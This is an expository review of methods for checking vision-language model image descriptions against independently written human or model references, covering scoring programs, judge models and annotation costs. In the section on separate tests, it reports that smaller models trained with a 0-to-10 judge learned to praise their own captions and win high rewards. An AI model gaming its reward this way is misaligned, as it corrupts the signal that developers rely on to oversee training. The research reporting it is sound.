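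The FBI moved towards this approach after wrongly matching a fingerprint from an investigation in Madrid to an American named Brandon Mayfield. According to *Biased and Biasing*, it did so partly in response to official findings that circular reasoning had contributed to the mistake. The first examiner had marked seven points on the print from Madrid, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's. FBI examiners also began to find details in the Madrid print that were not there, because Mayfield's print had suggested them. The resulting rule requires examiners to document the unknown print before they see a known one, and to document separately any differing details they later rely on.

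Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison*, recorded what examiners do when software enforces this order. Each of 170 examiners received 22 pairs of prints. They first saw only the unknown print and marked minutiae on it, the points where a ridge ends or splits. A known print then appeared beside it, and they could change their marks before deciding whether the prints matched.

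These examiners changed their marks, adding or deleting minutiae, in 90.3% of correct matches but only 28.1% of the time when they correctly ruled out a match. Most of the additions were probably harmless, because a matching print draws attention to real details that an examiner has overlooked. A panel that reviewed a small sample found most of the changes reasonable, but also found a few marks that nobody could have made without seeing the known print.

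Examiners reversed some of their judgements too. They rated some unknown prints as good enough to rule someone out but not to identify anyone, yet when the known print came from the same finger, they made an identification in 26% of these cases. So people do not always keep to what they first recorded. The examiners may have found it easier to change their minds because nobody had contradicted them, whereas the radiologists saw AI output that conflicted with their diagnoses.

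Only one examiner declared a false match. That examiner first marked 17 minutiae, then deleted 16, moved the other one and added 13 new ones. Someone who saw only the final version would have seen 14 marks, with no sign that 13 of them were new. The examiner rated the comparison as easy. Of the ten other examiners who received the same pair, eight ruled out a match and two could not decide.

However, a large change does not reliably indicate a mistake. Ulery and colleagues note that examiners also made extensive changes before reaching correct conclusions, and a single false match is very little evidence. The habits of the examiner who made it may be more informative. That examiner deleted an average of 7.5 minutiae per comparison, compared with 0.7 for the median examiner, and kept none of the original marks in 16 of 22 comparisons. An annotation project could likewise look for people who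 change an unusually large share of their answers to match the model's.

The study shows what examiners change when they have to record first, but it doesn't show whether recording first prevents false matches, because everyone in it worked under the rule. Some experts object to a strict sequence and prefer to move back and forth between the prints. Every examiner needs to return to the unknown print to look for discrepancies, and the rule allows this as long as the examiner documents what changed. An annotator should similarly be free to look at the kitchen image again after reading the model's text, as long as the original description stays locked.

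Reviewing the answers that annotators changed is a good way to find over-reliance on the model, but it misses cases where they wrongly kept their own answer. In the dog study, a reviewer who checked only the 70 changed answers would have missed more than a thousand remaining disagreements, and the AI was right in most of them. An adjudicator therefore needs to see both the changed answers and those that annotators kept despite a conflict with the model's text.

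Projects cannot count on annotators to ask for this help. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, while those who had answered before seeing it wanted one only 6% of the time. The software should therefore send such conflicts to an adjudicator automatically. In the dog study, the adjudicator would have reviewed roughly one answer in eight.

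A project that sends every conflict to an adjudicator may not need the annotator's second judgement, much as in the arrangement Berger and colleagues tested. The second judgement is still useful when a conflict comes from a slip or a difference in wording, which the annotator can explain in a few seconds.

None of this helps with the toaster if the annotator's free description left out the dark corner, which is a good reason to add a checklist.

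## Can independent descriptions be scored against a model's claims at scale?

A program can compare a person's description with a model's text in seconds, and the better programs agree moderately well with people about which of two model texts is better. They are much less reliable at identifying which claims are false, partly because descriptions leave out many true details of the image.

The studies of these programs examine model-written image text, so their results apply more directly here than those on clerks and radiologists. But they mostly compare scoring methods, and none tests whether people write better reference descriptions before seeing the model's text than with it in view.

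### Supported, contradicted or not mentioned

Scoring starts by splitting the model's text into claims, usually using a language model. A person or program then checks each claim against the reference description and labels the claim supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

The annotator's description of the kitchen supports four of the model's ten claims: the white cabinets, the window, the red cup and the cutting board. The annotator described three chairs, which contradicts the model's claim that there are four. The description does not mention the small knife, the kettle, the toaster, or the exact positions of the cup and the bread. Four of those five claims are true.

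Precision measures how much of the model's text is true, and recall measures how much of the reference it includes:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true claims}}{\text{all claims in the model's text}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference facts that the text mentions}}{\text{all reference facts}}$$

The model's precision is 8 out of 10. If the annotator's description contains ten facts, its recall is 7 out of 10, because it has the wrong number of chairs and leaves out the burner and the towel. The F1 score combines the two:

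$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is 0.75 here. Precision alone would favour models that write very little. When Deitke and colleagues asked their Molmo model for shorter captions, recall fell but accuracy could rise, because the captions were limited to prominent things that were easy to describe.

### Scoring claims the description does not mention

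Suppose a model makes 20 claims, 18 of them true, and a description has 60% coverage. The description will support about 10.8 of the true claims. If the program counts the unsupported claims as false, it will calculate a precision of 54%, but the true precision is 90%. In general, if coverage is $c$ and the true precision is $p$, this rule gives a precision of about $cp$.

Counting unmentioned claims as true instead overstates the model's accuracy. If the description also covers 60% of the points the model got wrong, it will contradict an average of 1.2 of the two false claims, and the other 0.8 will be counted as true.

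| How the program treats unmentioned claims | Claims it counts as true | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| As false | 10.8 of 20 | 54% |
| As true | 18.8 of 20 | 94% |
| By checking them correctly against the image | 18 of 20 | 90% |

The second rule would give 100% if both false claims were invented objects, because people describing a kitchen do not list the appliances it lacks.

Working systems differ in how they treat details that the human description doesn't mention. PoSh, the program that Ananthram and colleagues wrote for descriptions of art, in effect counts them as mistakes. Deitke and colleagues used a looser rule in cap F1, the measure that guided most of their design decisions for Molmo. To measure precision, GPT-4o reads transcripts of people describing the image aloud and labels each of Molmo's claims "consistent" or "inconsistent" with them. A claim that the transcripts don't mention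 fits neither label clearly, so the score depends on which one GPT-4o chooses.

Treating unmentioned claims as false can rank a less precise model first. A second model might make only five claims, all about prominent things that the description mentions, and get four right. It would score 80%, its true precision, while the more detailed model scores 54% despite a true precision of 90%. Dividing both scores by 60% to allow for coverage would not fix the ranking, because the description covers everything the brief model mentions, not just 60% of it.

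Adding describers helps less than it would if their omissions were independent, because people tend to leave out the same dull details. If three people each have 60% coverage and their omissions are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fact is $0.4^3$, or 6.4%. Together they would cover about 94% of the facts, and the first rule would give a precision of 84%. Now suppose that half of the facts are prominent and each describer mentions 95% of them, while the other half are dull and each describer mentions only 25%. Average coverage is still 60%, but three describers together cover only 79%, which gives a precision of 71%. Passing 94% would take eight describers.

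Those percentages are invented, but real references also omit true statements. Each image used for cap F1 has up to six transcripts, and Deitke and colleagues acknowledge that even these leave some out. Accurate descriptions can also overlap surprisingly little. In the study of art, most of the models made few mistakes, yet the best of the four covered only 50.1% of the information in the experts' descriptions.

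Clear instructions can narrow the gaps. For *CAPEval* (2026), a benchmark of 300 images, annotators had to describe everything present under five headings, including the subjects and the exact wording of any text. A second annotator reviewed each caption before the project split it into single statements, and people then verified every statement. This should produce a much better reference than an unprompted description, but in a detailed scene such as a kitchen, there is no clear point at which an annotator has described "everything present".

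### Checking the remaining claims against the image

It is better to use the description only for the claims it supports or contradicts, and to have a person check the rest against the image. In the example with 20 claims, the description supports 10.8 and contradicts 1.2, which leaves eight for a person to check, about seven of which are true.

How many more errors this catches depends on what the model got wrong. Suppose people who can see a claim accept half of the false ones, as clerks often did in the coding studies. If they check all 20 claims, they will accept one of the two false ones on average. If they check only the claims the description doesn't mention, they will see an average of 0.8 false claims and accept 0.4. But if both false claims are about objects the model invented, the description contradicts neither, so people will see both and still accept one on average.

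Invented objects will therefore usually end up among the unmentioned claims, along with many true but dull details. To keep the benefit of blind viewing, someone who has not read the model's description should check these claims by answering neutral questions that do not reveal the model's answer. A project can mix in questions that the reference already answers, to hide which ones come from doubtful claims and to measure the checker's accuracy. The case for neutral wording rests mainly on the experiments in which people followed answers they could see, not on a direct test with image descriptions.

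Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, automated the check against the image. Their program, DCScore, works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the text under test into the smallest statements that make sense alone, and people do the same for the reference.
2. A language model finds the statements in the text that the reference mentions or implies.
3. GPT-4o looks at the image and answers "yes" or "no" to whether each statement in the text is correct.

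Precision is the share of statements that GPT-4o accepts. For recall, DCScore gives credit for correct details that the reference lacks. If the two texts share $q$ statements, the reference has $r$ statements, and the model's text has $x$ additional correct ones, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{q + x}{r + x}$$

Suppose the reference has 15 statements and the model's text includes 11 of them, plus seven other correct ones. Ordinary recall would be 11 out of 15, or 73%. DCScore adds the seven to both numbers, which gives 18 out of 22, or 82%. This avoids penalising a detailed description when the reference is incomplete, but it also means that omissions lower the score less as the model adds correct statements. With 40 extra statements instead of seven, recall would be 93%, but the text would still lack the same four facts, which might include the towel hanging against the burner.

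For the final precision score, GPT-4o reads each claim and accepts or rejects it, much as an annotator does in text-visible checking. It does not use the human description, so if GPT-4o and the model under test both wrongly detect a toaster in a dark corner, a person's record that the corner is empty cannot correct the error. To get the benefit of blind viewing, a program would have to use contradictions between the human description and the model's claims as evidence, and have someone settle them.

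### Deciding whether two statements match

Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2025), give an example of valid captions for one image that share no content words. They found 71 automatic measures in 314 captioning papers, but the vast majority relied on the same five. Four of the five compare words or short phrases with those in a reference, and the fifth, SPICE, compares objects, attributes and relations. All five agreed only weakly with human ratings. A combination of several measures, fitted to one set of human ratings, agreed better with five other sets.

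Language models can recognise that "stove" and "cooker" may mean the same thing, but differences in detail are harder for them to judge. In the art study, for example, the expert wrote that a "bird" held a fish in its talons, while one model called it a falcon and another a hawk. The expert's description confirms that it is a bird but not which kind. A strict scoring program would reject both names, and a lenient one would accept both, though at least one name must be wrong.

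Counts are also hard to compare. "Three chairs" contradicts "four chairs", but "several chairs" is compatible with either. Ananthram and colleagues give the example of a reference that calls three figures a "trio". A program that looks for an object called a trio would wrongly mark it as missing from a text that describes each figure separately. PoSh instead asks a language model whether the text conveys each detail.

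The program also has to work out which object each detail belongs to. One model wrote that the man in the centre of a painting was pouring water, but the man on the right was. Both texts mention a central man and someone pouring water, so a program that checks for these details separately could miss the mistake. PoSh tries to find a distinguishing phrase for each object, such as "the woman in white", before checking the object's attributes and relations.

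The score also depends on how the program divides the text into claims. "A silver toaster beside the refrigerator" could count as one false claim or as three, about the toaster, its colour and its position. If each detail counts separately, a model that invents one object and describes it in detail could score worse than a model that invents two and says little about them. Projects need a fixed rule for dividing text and should use the same splitting program for every model.

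Each step adds some mistakes. On human-labelled examples, PoSh had an F1 score of 0.89 for extracting details from a text and 0.85 for deciding whether the other text contained them.

Larger models also make errors in matching. In *VCap*'s human evaluation of 500 images, annotators confirmed only 59% of the omissions and 44% of the inconsistencies that the judge model had listed, even after an automatic filter had removed obvious mistakes. A project that rejected every claim such a model listed as inconsistent would throw out more good claims than bad ones. A person therefore needs to check apparent contradictions against the image, as well as claims the description doesn't mention.

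Better language models should reduce these errors, but no amount of skill at matching can recover a fact that is missing from the description.

### How well the scores agree with people

The evidence for cap F1 is mostly indirect. Deitke and colleagues report that captions seemed better to them when the score rose. Across 22 experiments with different versions of their training method, cap F1 also correlated at 0.82 with the model's average score on 11 benchmarks, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. But the benchmarks mostly test question answering, and every version was trained on the project's own spoken descriptions.

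One of their other experiments suggests that the measure favours captions that resemble its references. A version of Molmo trained on GPT-4o's captions for the same images had a lower cap F1 than the standard version (52.9 against 54.1), but people preferred its answers in 55% of comparisons that did not end in a tie. Those comparisons covered many kinds of questions, so people may not have preferred its captions in particular. Still, when a project compares models with different writing styles, a higher score may not mean a more accurate description.

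DCScore has more direct support. Ye and colleagues had experienced annotators rate 500 captions, and the ratings correlated with DCScore at 0.66, compared with 0.42 for the next best of the 13 other measures. The published paper has the letter X where the number of annotators should be.

In the same study, it made little difference whether people or GPT-4o produced the references. The correlation was 0.66 with human references and 0.65 with GPT-4o references, but only 0.55 with short captions. That similarity is weak evidence that a model can replace a human describer, because the people who produced the references were given machine-written text to start from and so were not blind. Also, the reference affects only recall in DCScore, so a false statement in it cannot directly lower a model's precision.

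Ananthram and colleagues tested several programs on their art dataset, in which students had compared pairs of descriptions for mistakes, omissions and overall quality. The figures below are rank correlations with the students' judgements.

| Scoring method | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoSh | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| DCScore | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, with the image and the reference | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
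| SPICE | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Length of the description | −0.27 | 0.00 | −0.16 |

DCScore did better than PoSh on mistakes, which fits the argument for checking claims against the image, but the difference was small and the two programs use different language models. PoSh did well on mistakes even though it treats details missing from the reference as wrong, perhaps because the experts' references were unusually thorough, averaging 251 words. It would probably do worse if the reference were only a few sentences from an annotator.

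People do not agree perfectly about these descriptions either. The students' judgements correlated with an art historian's at 0.73 on mistakes, but only at about 0.5 on omissions and overall quality. These figures use a different kind of correlation from those in the table, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. Disagreement between people limits how closely a program can match their judgements.

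Choosing the better of two descriptions is also much easier than finding the errors in one. The researchers tested whether PoSh could find the words that the students had highlighted as wrong. Even at the most favourable threshold, its F1 score was 0.58, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. It did better at finding what the text had left out, scoring 0.68 against 0.50.

These programs are therefore more useful for comparing models over many images than for deciding whether one image contains a toaster. Random matching mistakes tend to cancel out in an average. On a separate set of web images, PoSh's ranking of 14 models had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from human judgements. But a consistent bias against detailed text or unfamiliar phrasing would not cancel out, however many images a project used.

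PoSh takes about two seconds per description and DCScore about 25, compared with 18 minutes for a student marking individual errors. A project could score every description automatically and have people check the lowest-scoring ones, plus a random sample of the rest to find out what the program misses.

### Descriptions as a training signal

Developers can use a description to reward a model during training as well as to test it afterwards. In an early example, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave human-written captions to the reward model so that it could compare an answer with facts a person had recorded, instead of relying only on the image.

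Ye and colleagues later rewarded models for individual claims, which other vision-language models checked without a human description. When they rewarded a small model only for the share of its claims that were correct, its score on their benchmark rose from 24.5 to 25.2. Rewarding only the number of claims cut the score to 10.0, and using both rewards raised it to 34.5. The benchmark uses DCScore, which checks claims in much the same way as the reward does, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy this kind of check.

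*VCap* deals most explicitly with incomplete references. It treats the reference as a partial description of the image. A vision-language model looks for facts in the reference that the new caption omits, and for claims in the caption that conflict with the reference. It then checks each apparent problem against the image, which overrides the reference when the two disagree. Claims that the reference doesn't mention are not supposed to count against the caption.

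The argument that this works comes from a simplified model. Suppose an image contains $N$ facts, the reference mentions $m$ of them at random, and the caption makes $e$ errors, each about a different fact. An error comes to light only if the reference mentions the fact in question. The chance that every error escapes notice is

$$P_{\text{escape}} = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

With 30 facts and two errors, this is 15% if the reference mentions 18 facts and 63% if it mentions six. A similar formula gives the chance that a caption with $c$ correct facts includes everything in the reference:

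$$P_{\text{complete}} = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1} \frac{c-i}{N-i}$$

With a reference of six facts, the chance is 3% for a caption that includes 18 of the 30 facts and 23% for one that includes 24. So even a poor reference rewards the model for making fewer errors and including more facts. A longer reference strengthens these incentives but doesn't change the best possible caption. In practice, the reward is a weighted sum of 0-to-10 scores for correctness, completeness and writing quality, not these probabilities.

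The argument depends heavily on assuming that the reference includes facts at random. If references never cover dark corners, the model can describe nonexistent objects there without penalty, however many images it trains on. The formula also assumes that every error conflicts with some fact that a reference could include. That is true of "four chairs", but a nonexistent toaster in an empty corner conflicts with a reference only if the reference records that the corner is empty.

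*VCap* used references written by the model being trained, not by humans. The original 8-billion-parameter model wrote the first set, and the version produced by the first round of training wrote the second. The references and captions therefore probably shared many omissions. Training still raised the model's factuality score on one benchmark from 76.3 to 81.5 in the first round and 86.4 in the second. In a test of the first round, removing the reference from the reward lowered the average score on that benchmark by 3.9 points, while removing the image lowered it by only 0.5. Even an imperfect second description can apparently help a judge model find problems.

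The reward agreed with human rankings of captions in 61.1% of comparisons on average. The researchers compare this with 50% for random guessing, but they counted ties as agreement, which inflates the 61.1%.

*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) uses captions from five vision-language models for each image instead of a single caption. A language model treats a detail as accurate only if at least three of the five captions mention it. It then compares the accepted details with the caption from the model being trained and writes a pass-or-fail test for each shortcoming. Tests for serious failures have a weight of 3, those for important gaps 2 and those for minor faults 1. The reward is the weighted share of tests that a new caption passes. For example, a caption that passes tests with weights of 3 and 1 but fails one with a weight of 2 gets a reward of 4 out of 6.

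Requiring a majority keeps an object invented by one model, such as the toaster, from affecting the reward, but it also discards any detail that only one or two models mention. If four of the five models omit the towel against the burner, the model in training loses no points for omitting it too. The method is therefore less effective at finding details that models usually miss than at teaching a model to include the common ones.

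Separate tests are still safer than a single overall score. In the same study, Huang and colleagues trained models with a judge that scored each caption from 0 to 10 against a reference. The smaller models learned to praise their own captions instead of describing the image. One earned high rewards even though its captions beat the untrained model's only 7.8% of the time. The judge's instructions included a good human description, but this did not prevent the problem because nothing made the judge check the caption against it point by point.

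### References that models write for themselves

*VCap* and *RubiCap* use model-written references for training, where other tests can show whether the model has improved. In a benchmark, the reference determines which answers count as right, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed.

For *PerceptionRubrics*, three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Seed-1.8, drafted descriptions and then ranked and rewrote one another's drafts for up to two rounds. The project discarded any image on which the models could not agree, and people checked the remaining descriptions. Gemini-3-Pro then helped turn the checked descriptions into more than 10,000 pass-or-fail criteria.

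This procedure removes many mistakes that only one model makes, but it keeps the mistakes that all three make, which an independent description could reveal. For example, the benchmark drops an image if only one model reports a toaster in a dark corner, but accepts the toaster as correct if all three report it. Discarding images on which the models disagree may also remove some of the most informative tests.

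The scoring makes such mistakes expensive. Each image has about four "must-right" criteria, and a caption that fails any of them scores zero:

$$S = G \times \frac{\text{other criteria passed}}{\text{all other criteria}}$$

Here $G$ is 1 if the caption passes every must-right criterion and 0 otherwise, because one wrong digit can make a financial table useless. But if the reference wrongly lists four chairs and that number becomes a must-right criterion, a model that correctly counts three will score zero. If 2% of these criteria were wrong, independently of one another, a perfectly accurate model would score zero on nearly 8% of the images.

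The top four of the 25 models in the results belong to the Gemini and Seed families, which both helped write the references. The benchmark may favour captions that resemble those families' own, or these may simply be the best models. Helping to write the references does not guarantee a high score, however. Seed-1.8 helped but is well below the leaders. GPT-5.2 also helped, yet GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 rank below several models from other families.

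The human evidence cannot settle the question. The researchers found that the benchmark ranked five models in the same order as public preference ratings, but none of the five was a Gemini or Seed model. They also had a second judge model score three models, which produced the same order as the first judge. However, both judges used the same criteria, so any mistake in a reference would have affected both.

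A more informative test would be to have people describe a sample of the images without seeing the drafts, and then to examine where their descriptions conflict with the official ones. The sample should include images that the project discarded because the three models disagreed.

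## Can a second model supply the independent description?

A second model can describe an image, or answer neutral questions about it, before any program compares the result with the text under review. This takes seconds and makes some models much better at judging, but the second model may misread the same part of the image as the first. The experiments test vision-language models, so they are weak evidence about human annotators, who may react differently to reading the text first.

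### Judges that prefer the richer answer

Developers often use a vision-language model as a judge by showing it an image, a question and two answers, and asking which answer is better. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that the image made little difference to the verdicts. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, agreed with people's preferences in 66.5% of comparisons with the image and 65.5% without it.

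The judges mostly picked the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, context or detail. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had also preferred that answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one. Zou and colleagues take that preference as a sign that the more informative answer was wrong. In one example, a judge chose an answer that named a park and claimed the name was inscribed on a bench. No name was visible in the image, and the same model correctly said so when the researchers asked it the question directly.

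Better perception would fix some judging mistakes, but not that one. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds by altering visual details in correct answers, such as a colour or a number, and having judges choose between the original and altered versions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, chose wrongly in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% of cases, it also answered a direct question about the image incorrectly, and in 16.4% it answered that question correctly but still chose wrongly. Making the judge describe the image first might help in the 16.4%, but it is unlikely to help in the 14.0%, because the description would probably contain the same mistake.

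### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues' remedy, called BIRCH, has three steps:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects what is wrong and removes what the image does not support. For example, it replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model cannot be confirmed.
2. It merges the corrected answers into a single text, called the anchor.
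3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

BIRCH raised agreement with people by 2.6 to 9.8 percentage points across eight models and two benchmarks. For one small model, it increased the time per comparison from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

In BIRCH, the judge reads both answers before it writes anything, much like an annotator who edits a draft, so BIRCH is not a describe-first protocol. If an answer mentions a toaster in the dark corner of the kitchen, the judge checks the corner with the word "toaster" already in its input, and may leave the toaster in the anchor. The advantage is that the anchor covers every detail that either answer mentions, but it is much less likely to include something that both leave out, such as the towel against the burner.

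Zou and colleagues also tested two methods that do describe first. In one, the judge answered the question before seeing the two candidates, then used its own answer as a reference. In the other, it first captioned the image. Answering first beat ordinary judging in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and captioning first did so in 8. The effect of answering first ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.9.

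| How GPT-4o judged | All comparisons | People preferred the richer answer | People preferred the plainer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| After answering the question itself | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| With BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

Answering first made GPT-4o better at rejecting detailed but wrong answers. However, GPT-4o also rejected good answers for including details that its own answer lacked, such as the correct position of a sign. With captions, judges instead accepted unsupported details that the caption could not confirm or rule out. Incomplete human descriptions cause the same trouble.

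The effect of answering first on overall accuracy also depends on how often people prefer the plainer answer. In these comparisons, they preferred the richer answer 68% of the time. Based on GPT-4o's figures, answering first would have raised its overall accuracy if people had preferred the plainer answer in more than about 46% of comparisons. BIRCH would still have done better, although even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was right less than half the time when people preferred the plainer answer.

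These scores compare a judge's choices with the preferences of people who read both answers while looking at the image, so a judge may score lower for rejecting a false claim that those people accepted. Zou and colleagues corrected labelling errors by hand, but they also had the answers in view.

### Hiding the text from the model that describes

The idea of answering check questions without seeing the draft comes from work on text. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a method in which a language model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. The simplest version writes and answers the questions in one prompt that includes the draft. The two-step version answers them in a separate prompt that leaves the draft out, and the factored version puts each question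 in its own prompt so that one wrong answer cannot influence the next.

Separating the questions does not give the model any new knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model with no outside data may confirm its own wrong answers. A model checking an image description has an advantage because it can re-examine the image.

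*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) reports the closest test of whether hiding the text helps. The test used 499 images of strange scenes, each with a question and a false sentence describing what one would normally expect to see. In the staged method, a model first writes an account of the image. In a second call, it receives the question, the false sentence and its own account, but not the image, and gives a final answer. Lai and Huang ran this method with the false sentence visible during the first step and with it hidden.

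| Model | Image and sentence together | Account first, sentence visible | Account first, sentence hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |

Hiding the sentence helped five of the six models, by 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and by 3 to 9 points for the other four, but it hurt Kimi-K2.5. For most models, working in two steps made a larger difference than hiding the sentence did. When Lai and Huang treated GPT-5.1's accounts alone as final answers, they scored only 49.7%, partly because an account does not always answer the question. A method modelled on chain-of-verification scored 43.9% with GPT-5.1.

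The results depend heavily on the wording of the false text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original sentences. When GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with the image and sentence together, and 85.0% with the staged method and the sentence hidden. The other three models in that test did better with the image and sentence together. A project therefore has to try both arrangements on its own images, with text from the model it wants to check. The experiment also differs from checking because the models received the false sentence as background information and were not asked to judge it.

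### Errors that judges miss even with the right answer

An accurate description helps only if the judge acts on it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this with FOCUS, a benchmark of more than 4,000 altered texts and images. To make the altered texts, Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 600 prompts about images, then rewrote its answers to introduce errors such as a wrong colour, a nonexistent object or a missing detail. People reviewed the answers and the alterations. Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 acted as judges.

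| What the judge did | What counted as a miss | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Scored an answer on its own | The faulty answer scored the same as the correct one | 25–48% |
| Compared the faulty and correct answers | The judge did not pick the correct one alone | 12–23% |
| Scored the faulty answer with the correct one as a reference | The faulty answer got full marks | 15–22% |

(The ranges cover the four judges and, in the first two rows, four styles of instructions.)

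The judges appeared to do best when comparing two answers, but they also preferred one answer in more than three-quarters of cases where the alteration was harmless, such as a paraphrase. Some of their apparent success may therefore come from a tendency to prefer one answer even when neither is worse. In other cases, a judge's explanation mentioned an error, but the judge did not lower the score.

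The result with a reference is the most relevant to describing first, and it is discouraging. Judges gave full marks to about one faulty answer in five, even though the reference was the text the faulty answer was made from and differed from it only in the planted error. When Khan and colleagues replaced the references with paraphrases, Gemini-3.1-Pro's misses rose from 15.1% to 18.8%, and an independent description would differ from the answer far more than a paraphrase does. Asking the judge for a verdict on each claim, instead of one overall score, should make contradictions harder to overlook.

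### When both models make the same mistake

Current models make mistakes on visual questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, some with images and some text-only. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. Models from several developers miscounted the coffee mugs without steam in one picture. The project built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the 73% is a share of failures on selected questions.

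A second description can easily expose some of these failures. If a model sometimes counts four chairs and sometimes three, asking it twice can reveal the inconsistency. On the text and image questions together, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they answered every variant correctly on every repetition for only 85.8% of the groups of related questions.

Other mistakes are more stable, and different models share them. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that a question asked about and measured how much six models' predicted answers changed. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the blur had almost no effect on 40% to 97% of the questions. These tended to be the same questions across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models. The correlation was 0.51 within a model family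 and 0.37 between families, so choosing a second model from another developer helps only a little. Zhang gives six examples that three models all got wrong with more than 99% confidence, so a project can't find such cases by looking for uncertain answers.

The six models were open and had at most about 32 billion parameters. Ignoring the blur did not always lead to mistakes, and on one benchmark a model made fewer errors on the questions where the blur had least effect. Stronger models may not share fewer mistakes, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set of results and 42% in another. Pairs of more accurate models did so more often.

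Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about a set of photographs and 200 are false, the same proportion as in the kitchen description. A second model answers a neutral question about each claim, and its answers agree with 90% of the true ones. They might also agree with 5% of the false claims if the two models' mistakes are largely unrelated, or with 40% if both models tend to make errors on the same hard-to-see details.

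| | Mostly unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that the second model contradicts | 190 | 120 |
| False claims that it repeats | 10 | 80 |
| True claims that it confirms | 720 | 720 |
| Share of confirmed claims that are false | 1.4% | 10% |

In general, if $e$ is the share of claims that are false, $s$ the chance that the second model repeats a false claim and $a$ the chance that it confirms a true one, then

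$$\text{share of confirmed claims that are false} = \frac{es}{es + (1-e)a}$$

When the two models share mistakes, agreement between them only halves the error rate, from 20% to 10%. A more accurate second model would confirm more of the true claims, but the error rate would barely change unless that model also repeated fewer of the false ones.

### What people should still check

Claims on which the two models disagree should go to a person, who can answer the same neutral question without seeing either model's answer. In the example with shared mistakes, the models disagree on 200 claims, 120 of them false. As with two human coders, someone should also check a random sample of the claims on which the models agree. In a sample of 100 of the 800 confirmed claims, about ten would be false.

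People should check a larger sample of some kinds of claim. Khan and colleagues recommend human review where a verdict depends on fine visual detail, and the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest adding counts and the colours of small objects. In the kitchen image, a person should count the chairs and check the dark corner even if both models report four chairs and a toaster.

For some questions, a model may be a better checker than a person. *FlowBench* (2026) has people and models answer spatial questions about real images, and GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as whether one object is near another, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. The comparison is rough because people and the model answered different subsets of the questions, but it gives a project little reason to send distance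 estimates to annotators.

Questions made from a model's claims cannot reveal what the model left out. To find out what both models tend to omit, people also need to describe a sample of the photographs under blind viewing or fill in a checklist.

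## What does the extra step cost, and do annotators keep doing it properly?

Describing an image before checking a model's text adds from under a minute to more than ten minutes per image, depending on how much detail the project requires and whether annotators speak or type. None of the projects below measured how many more errors the extra time catches, so anyone deciding whether the step is worth the time has to assume a figure.

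### Times and prices

Checking a short answer with the text in view takes very little time. For *DreamRealm* (2026), a project that edited photographs to make a model's wrong answers true, reviewers judged whether each edited image supported the answer. They checked 500 images an hour, at 0.0568 yuan each. They passed 28,960 of the 43,169 images that had survived the automatic checks, so they were not simply approving everything, but nobody measured how many bad images they let through.

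Long captions cost far more to check. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid an annotation company to correct model-written captions averaging more than 200 words. The price was 12 yuan for a caption that turned out to have no errors and 17 yuan for one that had some, 200 to 300 times the price of checking a short answer.

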